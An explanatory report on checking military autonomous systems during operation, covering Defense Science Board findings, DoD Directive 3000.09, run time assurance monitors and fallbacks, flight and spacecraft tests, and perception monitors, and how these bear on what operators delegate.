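# Checking military autonomous systems while they operate, and how this affects what operators hand over to them

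## What it means to check an autonomous system during a mission

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions to complete a set task without a human directing each one. Armed forces use or are developing such machines to fly, drive, search, navigate and, in some weapons, pick targets. Many systems let the operator either keep a task or hand it over, so how much the machine does depends partly on the operator. Delegation is the operator's decision to hand over a task, or a larger share of one.

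A pilot who commands a small uncrewed aircraft from her own cockpit may want to know whether there is a missile launcher in a valley. She can steer the aircraft's camera along the valley herself, which takes attention away from her own flying. Or she can mark the valley on a map, order a search and look away. If the search goes well, she saves several minutes. But if someone jams the aircraft's satellite navigation and it searches the next valley instead, or if its software mistakes the launcher for a lorry, she may fly on believing the way is clear.

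Military operators often do tasks themselves that a machine could do. One common explanation is that they lack real-time verification, which means checking whether a system is performing correctly while it operates, early enough to act on the answer. The value of much engineering work depends on whether this explanation is right. If it is, better instruments should change what operators hand over. But if operators hold back because of rules, habit, limited training or a bad experience, even instruments that work perfectly could change very little.

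### Testing, live checks and review

Engineers can learn a lot about a system by testing it before a mission. If a search system completes 300 independent trial flights without a failure, its testers can state with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of flights. A system with a 1% failure rate would complete all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But this estimate holds only for flights like the trials. Three hundred successes over a desert are weak evidence of how the system will perform over a snowy forest, and weaker still if an enemy there is trying to fool its camera.

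Military systems suffer from this more than commercial ones do. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, explains why. A company can often arrange the surroundings to suit its robots, as in a warehouse, and can leave the hard parts of a job to people. An armed force has to work in the place as it finds it, may be unable to put a person on the hard parts, and faces an opponent who is trying to defeat the machine. The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed possible causes of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. The list included coding errors and malfunctions, which testers can look for in advance, and degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks, which depend on what somebody else does during the mission.

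If a system keeps learning in service, its behaviour can change, and the 300 trial flights then no longer show how it will behave. The board concluded that such systems would outgrow their initial verification and validation, the engineering checks that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. Designers can avoid this by freezing the software before deployment, an option the board also described. Even then, each later update brings the problem back to some degree.

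After a mission, analysts can review flight logs and recorded video. After a strike, they can also try to determine what the weapon hit and with what effect, which is called battle damage assessment. These reviews come too late to help the pilot during the mission, but they do shape her next decision, which complicates the explanation under test. A pilot who has read twenty reviews that found no problems may hand over the search without any live check, much as she would rely on a wingman she had flown with for a year.

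A live check is useful only if it leaves the operator time to act. The intervention window is the time between a warning and the last moment when stopping or correcting the system still helps. Suppose the uncrewed aircraft is drifting toward a border and a warning sounds two minutes before it would cross. If turning it around takes thirty seconds, the pilot has ninety seconds to decide. Even an accurate warning would be useless ten seconds before the border, because the aircraft could not turn in time.

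The checker can be a person or a machine. Engineers can add a monitor, a separate function that watches the system and signals when it breaks a stated condition or is about to. In designs called run time assurance, a trusted monitor can also override the controller. Where the decision stays with a person, analysts can model it as a comparison of expected losses that includes the chance of catching a failure in time.

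### The Defense Science Board's argument

An earlier Defense Science Board report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), named operators' lack of trust as a barrier to wider use. Operators doubted that a given unmanned system would work as intended. The board also blamed poor design and said the services had rushed systems into war zones without enough support, training or worked-out ways of using them.

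The report's co-chairs listed autonomous functions that had been shown to work but were still underused, including automated take-off and landing, navigation between set waypoints, and automatic return to base after a lost radio link. An operator with a working link can see fairly easily whether an aircraft is landing or following its waypoints, so missing live checks probably don't fully explain the reluctance to use these functions. The co-chairs did not say how much each cause contributed to the underuse of each function.

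By 2016 the board had made trust central to its argument. It held that designers must build a system that is trustworthy for its intended missions. They must also build it so that people or other machines can readily determine after deployment whether it is "operating reliably and within its envelope of competence" (the range of conditions in which it can do its job), and can act if it is not. The board reasoned that conditions vary from mission to mission, so a system's trustworthiness varies too, however good the design. Because nobody can measure that variation in advance, someone has to assess it "at run-time", while the software is executing.

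The board listed barriers to such an assessment, several of which concern what the machine can detect. A machine may sense and reason so differently from its human teammates that they cannot second-guess it. It may also lack awareness of its own state or surroundings. It can easily report a low battery, but ice on a wing is harder to report. If an enemy feeds false satellite signals to a navigation receiver, the receiver may keep reporting the wrong position with no sign of a fault, and a monitor that takes its data from that receiver will have the same error.

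Other barriers arise between the machine and its operator. The board recalled airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was commanding a climb to abort the landing. Every component could work and the combination still fail, because neither the crew nor the computer had clear information about the other's goal. Clumsy interfaces make this problem worse when operators have only seconds to act, and machines that learn may come to behave in ways their operators don't expect.

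The barrier that bears most directly on live checking bundles together four properties which machines often have too little of.

*Observability* is the degree to which teammates can see the machine's current state and what it is doing. For example, the pilot's uncrewed aircraft might lose satellite navigation and start estimating its position from speed and heading, while its icon on her map looks the same as before. She would then have no way of knowing that she should ask how well the aircraft is navigating.

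*Predictability* concerns what the machine will do next. A robotic supply vehicle might have good observability, displaying its position and speed accurately, but give no sign that it is about to swerve off the road to avoid a crater. Soldiers walking on that side of the road would then be in danger.

*Directability* means that a human or another machine can intervene in time to correct the system or end its action. An undersea vehicle that receives orders only when it surfaces, every six hours, is barely directable in between. A commander who learns that a friendly submarine has entered its area can do little except wait for the vehicle to surface.

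*Auditability* is the ability to keep a tamper-proof and comprehensible record of the reasoning behind a decision. If an air-defence battery fires on a friendly aircraft, investigators need to know which radar track it acted on and why it classed that track as hostile. The board had review after the event in mind, so auditability does not help the crew during the engagement.

These properties are useful mainly in combination, because an operator needs observability to know when to intervene and directability to do so. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for artificial intelligence in US national security, includes both in its definition of controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action. In 2016 the board classed observability and directability as likely in the near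 term, and mutual predictability between humans and machines as possible in the long term.

Some of the board's remedies would build confidence before take-off rather than check the system during the mission. It suggested giving human teammates a training history of the machine, comparable to a soldier's service record, and having people and machines rehearse missions together so that each can anticipate what the other will do. The board based its 2016 recommendations to designers on briefings and its members' expert judgment. The study makes a good case that operators need information while the system is running, but finding out whether they delegate differently once they have it would require evidence of how they behave.

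### Directive 3000.09 and its classes of weapon

Parts of this are already US policy for weapons. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in US weapon systems, in November 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), sorts these systems by what the operator does.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if a sailor picks the target ship and the missile finds its own way there. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar of a certain type would be one example. The Directive also defines a subset of autonomous weapons, called operator-supervised, that are designed to let a human end an engagement before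 the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has malfunctioned. The usual example is a ship's defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself while the crew stands ready to stop it. This definition implies real-time verification, because the crew must recognise a malfunction in time to prevent unacceptable damage.

The Directive generally requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, and the level can differ between weapons and situations. The Directive is more specific about checks during a mission, requiring an interface that trained operators can readily understand, transparent feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.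 A weapon must also keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from the operator.

These clauses cover observability and directability only in outline. They do not specify how quickly feedback must arrive, and "status" could mean anything from a battery reading to an estimate of whether the weapon has identified its target correctly. Legislators have tried to add detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a framework that a Senate panel approved in the summer of 2026 would require adequate monitoring data for controllers, a means of termination, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A separate U.S. Senate bill (2026) would require that operators remain able to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate a system that shows it.

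The January 2023 version of the Directive appears to be still in force in December 2026. President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, giving the Defense Department 90 days to issue an update. That deadline passed in early September, but no new version had been publicly reported by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the order also requires a review every year, which gives the Directive its first fixed revision cycle. Senator Ruben Gallego had warned against haste, asking the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Shorter testing would leave more problems to be caught by checks during a mission.

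Some critics think the central rule is already gone. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on artificial intelligence "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement. The word "apparently" is warranted, because months later the Arms Control Association still described the requirement as established in the Directive, and the June order to update the Directive presupposes that it remained in effect.

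The Directive has limited relevance to delegation in general because it does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. If the pilot's search aircraft is unarmed and used only for observation, the Directive does not cover her choice. Nor does it cover most decisions about letting a machine drive, navigate or land.

### Permission, willingness and trust

An operator can delegate only what she has been allowed to delegate. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon have a duty to act with care and within the law. Those who authorize and direct its use decide what the operator may delegate, and within those limits she chooses how much she is willing to delegate.

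Pilots may keep steering uncrewed aircraft by hand even when their squadron allows the aircraft to search alone. Or a pilot may be eager to hand over the search, but her commander forbids it because friendly troops are in the area. Usage figures alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. If crews switch a function on in 5% of flights, they may distrust it, or a rule may limit it to those flights.

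International debate is almost entirely about how much autonomy to allow. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, lists the competing wordings: "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, clear human responsibility in NATO's principles, and "meaningful human control" in a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. A government could adopt any of these and still not know whether its operators would use the autonomy that wording allows.

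Researchers commonly measure trust as an attitude that people report, for instance by rating a system from one to seven. Delegation is something people do, and it may not match the trust they report. A pilot might rate the search aircraft a six but steer it herself because she has time to spare and a missed launcher could kill her. Another might rate it a three but hand over the search because two other aircraft need her attention. Higher trust ratings after a status display is added therefore don't by themselves show that operators delegate more.

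Operators' behaviour towards a system includes both reliance and compliance. Reliance means leaving the system in charge of a task. Experimenters often measure it as the share of time the system is engaged, so using it for 18 minutes of a 20-minute search counts as 90% reliance. Compliance means acting on a prompt or recommendation from the system. If the aircraft flags ten possible launchers and the pilot looks at four, her compliance is 40%, even though she may leave the search mode on throughout. A single figure for "use of automation" would hide this combination of high reliance and low compliance.

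The term "level of autonomy" describes how much a system may do before a human must approve or can intervene. The 2012 Defense Science Board report criticized this idea as a tool for designers. Its co-chairs objected that scales of autonomy draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator, and wrongly imply that a vehicle will stay at one level for a whole mission. The pilot might let the aircraft fly the route alone, take over the camera to look at something among the trees, and hand it back a minute later. The term is still useful for stating how much autonomy was available to an operator at a given moment.

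More delegation is not always better. Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and how well the system performs. If the aircraft finds only six launchers in ten, a pilot's trust is badly calibrated when she always hands over the search and believes the result. A good live check would expose the weakness, and she would then delegate less. So if real-time verification governs delegation, it should lead operators to hand over more when the check shows the system working and take tasks back when it shows the system failing. An experiment that compares only average delegation with and without a check could miss a large effect because the increases and decreases cancel out.

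## Onboard monitors that take over when a safety limit is near

In the earlier example, the search aircraft drifted toward a border and a warning gave the pilot ninety seconds to decide what to do. With run time assurance, she doesn't have to decide, because the trusted monitor turns the aircraft back whenever it comes too close to the border, whether or not she is watching. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) wrote that this approach was becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in real-world autonomous systems.

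### The controller, the monitor and the fallback

The design starts with a controller that nobody has fully verified, which may be a neural network, an off-the-shelf autopilot or even a human pilot. The controller issues a command, such as a roll rate or an acceleration, many times a second. Run time assurance adds trusted software between the controller and the flight controls, and this software either passes each command on or replaces it.

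The standards body ASTM International covers this kind of monitor for uncrewed aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). The standard surrounds the untrusted controller, or "complex function", with four trusted components. An input manager collects sensor data and checks that they are consistent. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor commands a switch to disconnect the complex function, and a recovery function takes over. The recovery function is a simpler, trusted fallback, such as climbing, turning back or landing.

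The threshold lies inside the limit it protects so that the fallback has room to work. If the limit is the border, the threshold might be a line two kilometres short of it. The aircraft must never cross the limit, and ASTM counts any crossing as a failure of the whole run time assurance system.

Hobbs and colleagues describe one common way for a monitor to decide when to take over. The monitor predicts where the aircraft will be one step later if it follows the controller's command, then simulates the fallback from that position. If the simulated aircraft stays within its limits and ends up somewhere it can safely remain, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the fallback starts immediately. It should still work, because the previous check already simulated it from the aircraft's present position.

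Where a vehicle can "safely remain" depends on the vehicle. A truck can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its fallback might end with it circling over clear ground. Some fallbacks only get the vehicle out of danger and give control back, while others finish the task more crudely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the fallback need not do everything the advanced controller does. The pilot may therefore get her aircraft back undamaged but with half the valley unsearched.

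### Why the trusted part is easier to verify

Neural networks that control vehicles are small by current standards. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) report that they usually have two to six hidden layers with 32 to 512 units each, which comes to between about a thousand and more than a million connection weights. Mathematical methods can prove properties of such networks, but only for small problems and short periods of time.

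Commercial aviation considers a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't demonstrate a rate that low. By the same arithmetic that gave 300 trial flights in the previous section, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show it with 95% confidence.

With run time assurance, engineers have to show that the monitor triggers in time and that the fallback works from every state in which it might trigger. They don't also have to show that the network flies well, which would be harder. Neither proof depends on how the network reaches its decisions, so a larger network doesn't make the proofs harder, and engineers don't have to repeat them each time they retrain it. This removes part of the problem with software updates, but only for the limits that the monitor protects.

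The idea predates the current interest in neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the Simplex architecture of the late 1990s, in which a simple, reliable controller backed up a high-performance one. They also explain two rules that make the revised standard demanding in practice. First, the trusted components must meet the same level of assurance that the untrusted function would have needed. Second, for every condition in which the untrusted function will operate, there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, designers must build it or forbid operation in that condition. A level turn, for instance, cannot serve as a fallback in a narrow canyon. The guarantee may therefore reduce the number of places where an operator can use the system.

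The proofs also rest on assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) lists a correct monitor, a safe fallback, and conditions under which switching between controllers preserves safety. Good sensor data matter as much, because false satellite signals can mislead both the monitor and the aircraft. The input manager is meant to catch such errors by comparing independent measurements, such as the satellite position and the position estimated from speed and heading, against a model of how the aircraft moves. A false position that drifts slowly enough might still go undetected.

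Hobbs and colleagues advise against run time assurance where a simple controller would be enough or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. Run time assurance adds cost, components that can fail, and software that an attacker can target.

### How early the monitor must trigger

A car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that obey a limit now from states in which the vehicle can keep obeying it. A useful monitor has to check whether the vehicle is in the second kind of state.

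Suppose an uncrewed supply vehicle is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward the marked edge of a minefield. Its sensors, computer and brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and it then slows by 4 m/s every second. With v for speed, τ for the delay and b for the braking rate, the distance it needs is

vτ + v²/(2b) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 m.

The monitor must trigger at least 60 m from the edge of the minefield. If it triggered at 59 m, the vehicle would stop a metre inside the minefield even if the fallback worked perfectly. If a soldier had to notice a warning and press a button, and this took two more seconds, the vehicle would travel another 40 m, so the warning would have to come at 100 m. At double the speed, 40 m/s, the automatic system would need 220 m even without the soldier's delay.

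The 60 m figure assumes that all of the monitor's information is exact. The table adds some plausible errors one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| What the designers allow for | Trigger distance |
|---|---|
| Exact measurements and good brakes | 60 m |
| Position wrong by up to 5 m | 65 m |
| True speed up to 1 m/s above the measured speed | 71 m |
| Wet ground, braking at only 3 m/s² | 89 m |
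| A further 10 m of safety margin | 99 m |

On a dry day with accurate sensors, this vehicle would stop 39 m short of the minefield. If it were about to turn onto a track that runs 80 m from the minefield's edge, it would brake hard about a second before the turn, although it was never in danger. An automatic takeover that the operator considers unnecessary or too early, like this one, is called a nuisance activation.

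For a given set of sensors and brakes, designers can reduce nuisance activations only by accepting a greater risk that the monitor triggers too late. The right balance depends on the task. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift, whose doors should reopen too often rather than close on somebody. An unneeded takeover in a combat aircraft could do much more harm. They suggest comparing designs by how often the system activates, how much it changes the command, how close to the limit it acts, and how much freedom it leaves the main controller.

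The first edition of F3269, from 2017, told manufacturers to keep false and nuisance triggers to a minimum because they undermine users' confidence. The choice of margin therefore affects delegation as well as safety. An engineer who adds 10 m to the margin "to be safe" may cause so many nuisance triggers that operators switch the system off. The designers of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system took this danger seriously.

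### Switching and filtering

The simplest systems switch completely from the controller to the fallback. Near a limit, this can cause chatter, in which control switches rapidly between the two and wears out the machinery. Designers can prevent this by latching the switch, so that the fallback keeps control until the vehicle meets a release condition or a person hands control back.

A filter works more gradually. It changes the controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that measures the safety margin. Engineers calculate h from the vehicle's current state, such as its position and speed, and the system must keep it at or above zero. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

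dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where t is time, dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When the margin is large, −α(h) is a large negative number and the vehicle may use up its margin quickly. As the margin shrinks, so does the permitted rate. At h = 0 the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so the margin cannot shrink any further. A vehicle that starts with h at or above zero therefore stays there, as long as the model of its motion is accurate and some command that it can physically carry out always meets the condition.

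For the supply vehicle, the margin could be h = d − 10 − v²/8, where d is the distance to the minefield in metres and v is the vehicle's speed in m/s. The 10 m covers the distance travelled during the delay at speeds up to 20 m/s, and v²/8 is the braking distance. If u is the vehicle's acceleration, dh/dt = −v − vu/4. If the designers choose α(h) = 0.5h, with time in seconds, the condition at 20 m/s reduces to u ≤ 0.1h − 4.

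At 100 m from the minefield, h is 40 and u can be at most zero, so the vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it were still doing 20 m/s at 80 m, it would have to brake at 2 m/s² or more. At 60 m, where the switching system would have triggered, it would have to brake at the full 4 m/s². The filter therefore intervenes 40 m earlier than the switching system, but gently at first. With α(h) = 2h, it would not intervene until 70 m and would then brake much more sharply. The choice of α therefore affects how the takeover feels to the people using the vehicle.

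When several limits apply at once, a filter can account for them all in one calculation, but separate switching monitors may trigger different manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. Under this design, an aircraft about to hit a hillside beside a geofence (a boundary set in software) would avoid the hill but might cross the fence. That is sensible on a test range, but it could cause an international incident if the fence follows a border.

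### A hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

Deciding which limits a monitor should enforce, and what its crew must know, is separate from proving that it enforces them. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) worked out these limits and crew needs for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter would stop the wingman from colliding with the lead or leaving the test range. A second monitor would disconnect the experiment if the aircraft exceeded limits such as those on airspeed and load, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

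The analysts diagrammed every command and feedback signal, then asked how each could cause harm if it was absent, wrong or badly timed, or if it lasted too long or too briefly. They did this before anyone had built the system, and the study included no flights. They assumed daylight, clear weather, planned manoeuvres and no enemy.

The exercise showed that the design needed more signals so that the crew could see the network's status and plan, and know whether the network or the pilot was controlling the aircraft. The crew also needed a way to adjust the filter or turn it off. The analysts had found gaps in what the Defense Science Board calls observability and directability, even though the design already had three layers of protection.

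Changing the geofence in flight caused another problem. If someone drew the new fence too close to the aircraft, no filter could turn the aircraft away in time. The analysts decided that the interface should check each new fence before sending it to the filter, and tell the pilot if the aircraft could not avoid crossing it.

The same position reports went to the network, the filter, the second monitor and the crew. If the lead aircraft reported the wrong position, the filter would keep the wingman a safe distance from that position, not from the aircraft itself. The study therefore called for both aircraft to check whether reported values were reasonable and to have a plan for when they were not. The safety pilot could also look out of the window, which an operator on the ground could not do.

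For an operator, the study's most useful finding is that the filter would not enforce four "soft" constraints, which the network would learn to respect in training. One was that within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. The others were to keep the lead in view, close smoothly and stay out of its jet wash. The study required that someone tell the safety pilot about these exceptions. Without that warning, a pilot could easily take an inactive filter as a sign that the network was flying well, when it meant only that the aircraft was not about to hit the lead or leave the range.

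### Flight tests on aircraft

A filter has since flown on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that was one of the two aircraft proposed for Have Leash. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break its limits. The software, called Guardrails, mixed the pilot's command with a fallback, a level 180-degree turn:

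actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command.

The weight λ is close to zero when the aircraft is well inside the safe region and rises to one at the edge. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In a geofence test, he tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the fence, and the software kept the aircraft flying alongside it. The last tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a g-force limit, and in one the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits for ten minutes.

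The altitude and geofence limits held, but the aircraft overshot the g-force limit, set at between 0.2 and 4 g in the dedicated test, by fractions of a g. The software had limited the command on the assumption that the aircraft would respond with a simple lag, but the real response was more complicated. The error was small, but it shows that a proof about a model may not hold fully for the real machine.

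Other results could affect how welcome such a system would be. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the software began to intervene fairly far above the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose to leave him more. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. None of the limits covered this, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

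The team did not test the filter with a neural network in control, although the VISTA can fly under one. In theory the filter should work the same whatever the source of the command, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a fairly severe test, but a network might issue rapid or erratic commands that no pilot would. The flights did not test avoidance of other aircraft either. Singletary is also chief executive of 3Laws, a company that turns this research into products.

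Shield AI, which makes software for military aircraft, has flown an autonomous controller and a monitor together. Logan (2025) reports in *Resilient Shield*, a company statement, that a ground collision monitor designed to comply with F3269 first flew on a Cessna 170 in June 2025 and gave "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain. In August, on a remote-control aircraft, the monitor intervened when the company's Hivemind software planned a route into simulated terrain. In November, a Bearhawk 5 light aircraft flew four scenarios with other traffic and one with both traffic and terrain. Logan does not give the number of trials, failures or false alarms, so the statement shows that the combination can work but not how often.

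Some dangers are hard to define as a limit. Test pilots fly aircraft whose behaviour engineers only partly know, so nobody can calculate exactly where a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from simulated flights when to alert the pilot and whose alerts are statistically calibrated. Monitors of this kind can cover more dangers, but their guarantee is weaker because the calibration is only as good as the match between the simulations and the real flight.

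### Tests on spacecraft

Spacecraft have long had a crude form of run time assurance. When a fault occurs, many go into "safe mode", pointing their solar panels at the Sun and trying to contact the ground. This protects the spacecraft but stops its work. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a US Air Force research effort to build more targeted interventions that would prevent unsafe commands while keeping a spacecraft on its mission.

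Simulations suggest that filters can keep a learned controller within simple limits. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) compared a learned controller with and without a filter as it turned a spacecraft that had to avoid pointing in a forbidden direction. With the filter, the controller obeyed the constraint. The study covered only one forbidden zone and did not include a flight test.

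In a 2026 study by Hobbs and colleagues, a neural network steered a small satellite, a 6U CubeSat, in orbit. The satellite had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and keep it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor, and eight that added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands and showed that the commands came too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

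In orbit, the Sun moved toward the target direction and the network turned the sensor away. The sensor stayed the required 45 degrees from the Sun, but after about 1,250 seconds it was more than 30 degrees off target. The team also had a "watchdog", a statistical model that predicts the network's performance from its internal activity. When they applied it to the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the pointing failure.

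Six minutes could give an operator ample time to intervene, enough to assign the observation to another satellite. But this was one episode, and the study gives no false alarm rate. It also leaves the performance of the run time assurance system to a later publication.

### Safe behaviour and successful missions

The CubeSat kept its sensor safe but stopped doing its job. A monitor that checked only the angle to the Sun would have detected no problem. The main limit of run time assurance is that it verifies only that a written constraint holds, and an operator usually wants to know more.

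*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests with randomised faults in the high-level commands to a simulated vehicle. Monitoring only the vehicle's safety did not keep it on its intended mission. The paper proposes another monitor, which checks whether each command is allowed under the mission before the vehicle carries it out. This helps where engineers can write the mission as rules, such as "stay in the assigned lane", but it can't catch a mistake in those rules.

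The pilot's search aircraft could obey every limit and still search the wrong valley or miss the launcher. Checking its position, speed and altitude doesn't show whether an object on the ground is a launcher or a lorry. Likewise, a monitor could help keep an autonomous weapon within the area and time its commander had set, as Directive 3000.09 requires, without checking whether the weapon was about to strike a tank or a tractor.

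Run time assurance should therefore matter most to operators who are reluctant to hand over control because they fear a crash or a border crossing. It gives a pilot who does the search herself because she doubts the camera software no new reason to hand that task over. Engineers could in principle write "strike only tanks" as a constraint, but the monitor would then need its own reliable way of recognising a tank, which requires a check on perception.

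## Checks on whether the system sees correctly and achieves its task

An altimeter measures the search aircraft's height, but no instrument on board can confirm whether an object is a hostile missile launcher. If one could, the aircraft would use it for the search. The pilot may find out hours later from a ground patrol, or sooner if the object fires at her. During the mission, a check on perception therefore has to measure something that tends to accompany a correct identification.

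*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary safety monitors are hard to apply here. For many vision tasks, only another neural network can practically provide a second answer to compare with the first. Engineers also can't easily write rules about the activity of a network's artificial neurons, because that activity has no clear meaning for safety.

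### Confidence scores

Most recognition software attaches a confidence score to each answer, such as "launcher, 0.9". An operator can use these scores if they are well calibrated. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) defines calibration as a match between confidence and accuracy, so about 60% of the answers that score 0.6 should be right. The operator could then check anything below 0.8 herself and accept the rest.

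Calibration describes groups of answers. If a calibrated system gives 100 objects a confidence score of 0.9 each, about ten of the answers are wrong, but the scores don't show which ten. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), models calibrated in one setting also frequently give unreliable confidence scores in another, for example under different lighting.

Recalibrating the scores for the new conditions solves only part of the problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but fog still made the software worse at locating objects. In fog, the pilot might get perfectly calibrated scores of 0.5, but half of the answers with that score would still be wrong. The developers had also set their thresholds on clear images, so they could not guarantee how many objects the software would miss in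 fog.

An object of an unknown type causes a different error. If the training images showed only launchers, tanks and ordinary lorries, the software may classify a timber lorry with a long load as one of these. An enemy who builds decoys is trying to cause this error. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Known Meets Unknown* how unknown objects that resemble a known class often receive unjustifiably high confidence. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) concludes that a high score does not show enough evidence to accept the class.

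If the software misses a launcher, it produces no detection and therefore no confidence score. The pilot's map shows an empty valley, just as it would if no launcher were there.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Another kind of monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, checks whether the image resembles the training images, regardless of the network's answer. The idea is that a network usually does worse on unfamiliar images.

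Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range the designers had planned for. The second, an out-of-distribution monitor, compared each image's brightness, saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. The third checked for unusual activity inside the software's neural network.

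The software made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images, under a strict standard that counted even a loosely drawn box around the runway as an error. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images with errors, or 9.7% of all images. But they rejected another 31.1% of all images on which the software was right, so only about 24% of their rejections were real errors. An aircraft relying on this system would have lost its runway detection on two images in five. Dario and colleagues judged this availability too low for safety-critical use. They had chosen a small network that could run in real time on board, and a larger one would probably make fewer errors.

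They then corrupted the images. With light random noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected almost every image, although the software still got 68% of them right. With a moderate frosted blur, the software failed on 38.6% of the images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those failures, presumably because the blur barely changed the four measured properties.

Many errors happen on ordinary images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tried to predict when a widely used object detector would miss a person in everyday photographs. They measured how often a monitor ranked an image with a missed person as more suspicious than an image without one, so guessing would score 50%. Three out-of-distribution methods, which look for unusual images, scored between 52% and 54%. This makes sense, because a picture of a small figure half hidden behind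 a wall is not unusual.

Zimmermann and colleagues also built a monitor that learned from examples of the detector's own misses, and it scored 93%. When the monitor's threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The gain was much smaller in rain, snow and fog (from 66.1% to 71.4%) and across six unfamiliar kinds of image, which included sketches and tattoos as well as bad weather (from 29.1% to 34.2%). The monitor has to run a second large network, which takes time, and an attacker might design a pattern that fools both the detector and the monitor.

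A monitor trained on past misses is probably the better choice for the pilot where the developers know the terrain well, but she would have much less reason to rely on it over new terrain or against new camouflage.

### A second sensor

Radar works through cloud and darkness, so a radar image can serve as a check on the camera. Suppose each sensor misses 10 launchers in 100. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same launcher only once in 100 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so adding radar reduces the misses tenfold. But if five of the 100 launchers are parked under bridges, where neither sensor can detect them, both miss at least those five, and adding radar halves the misses at best.

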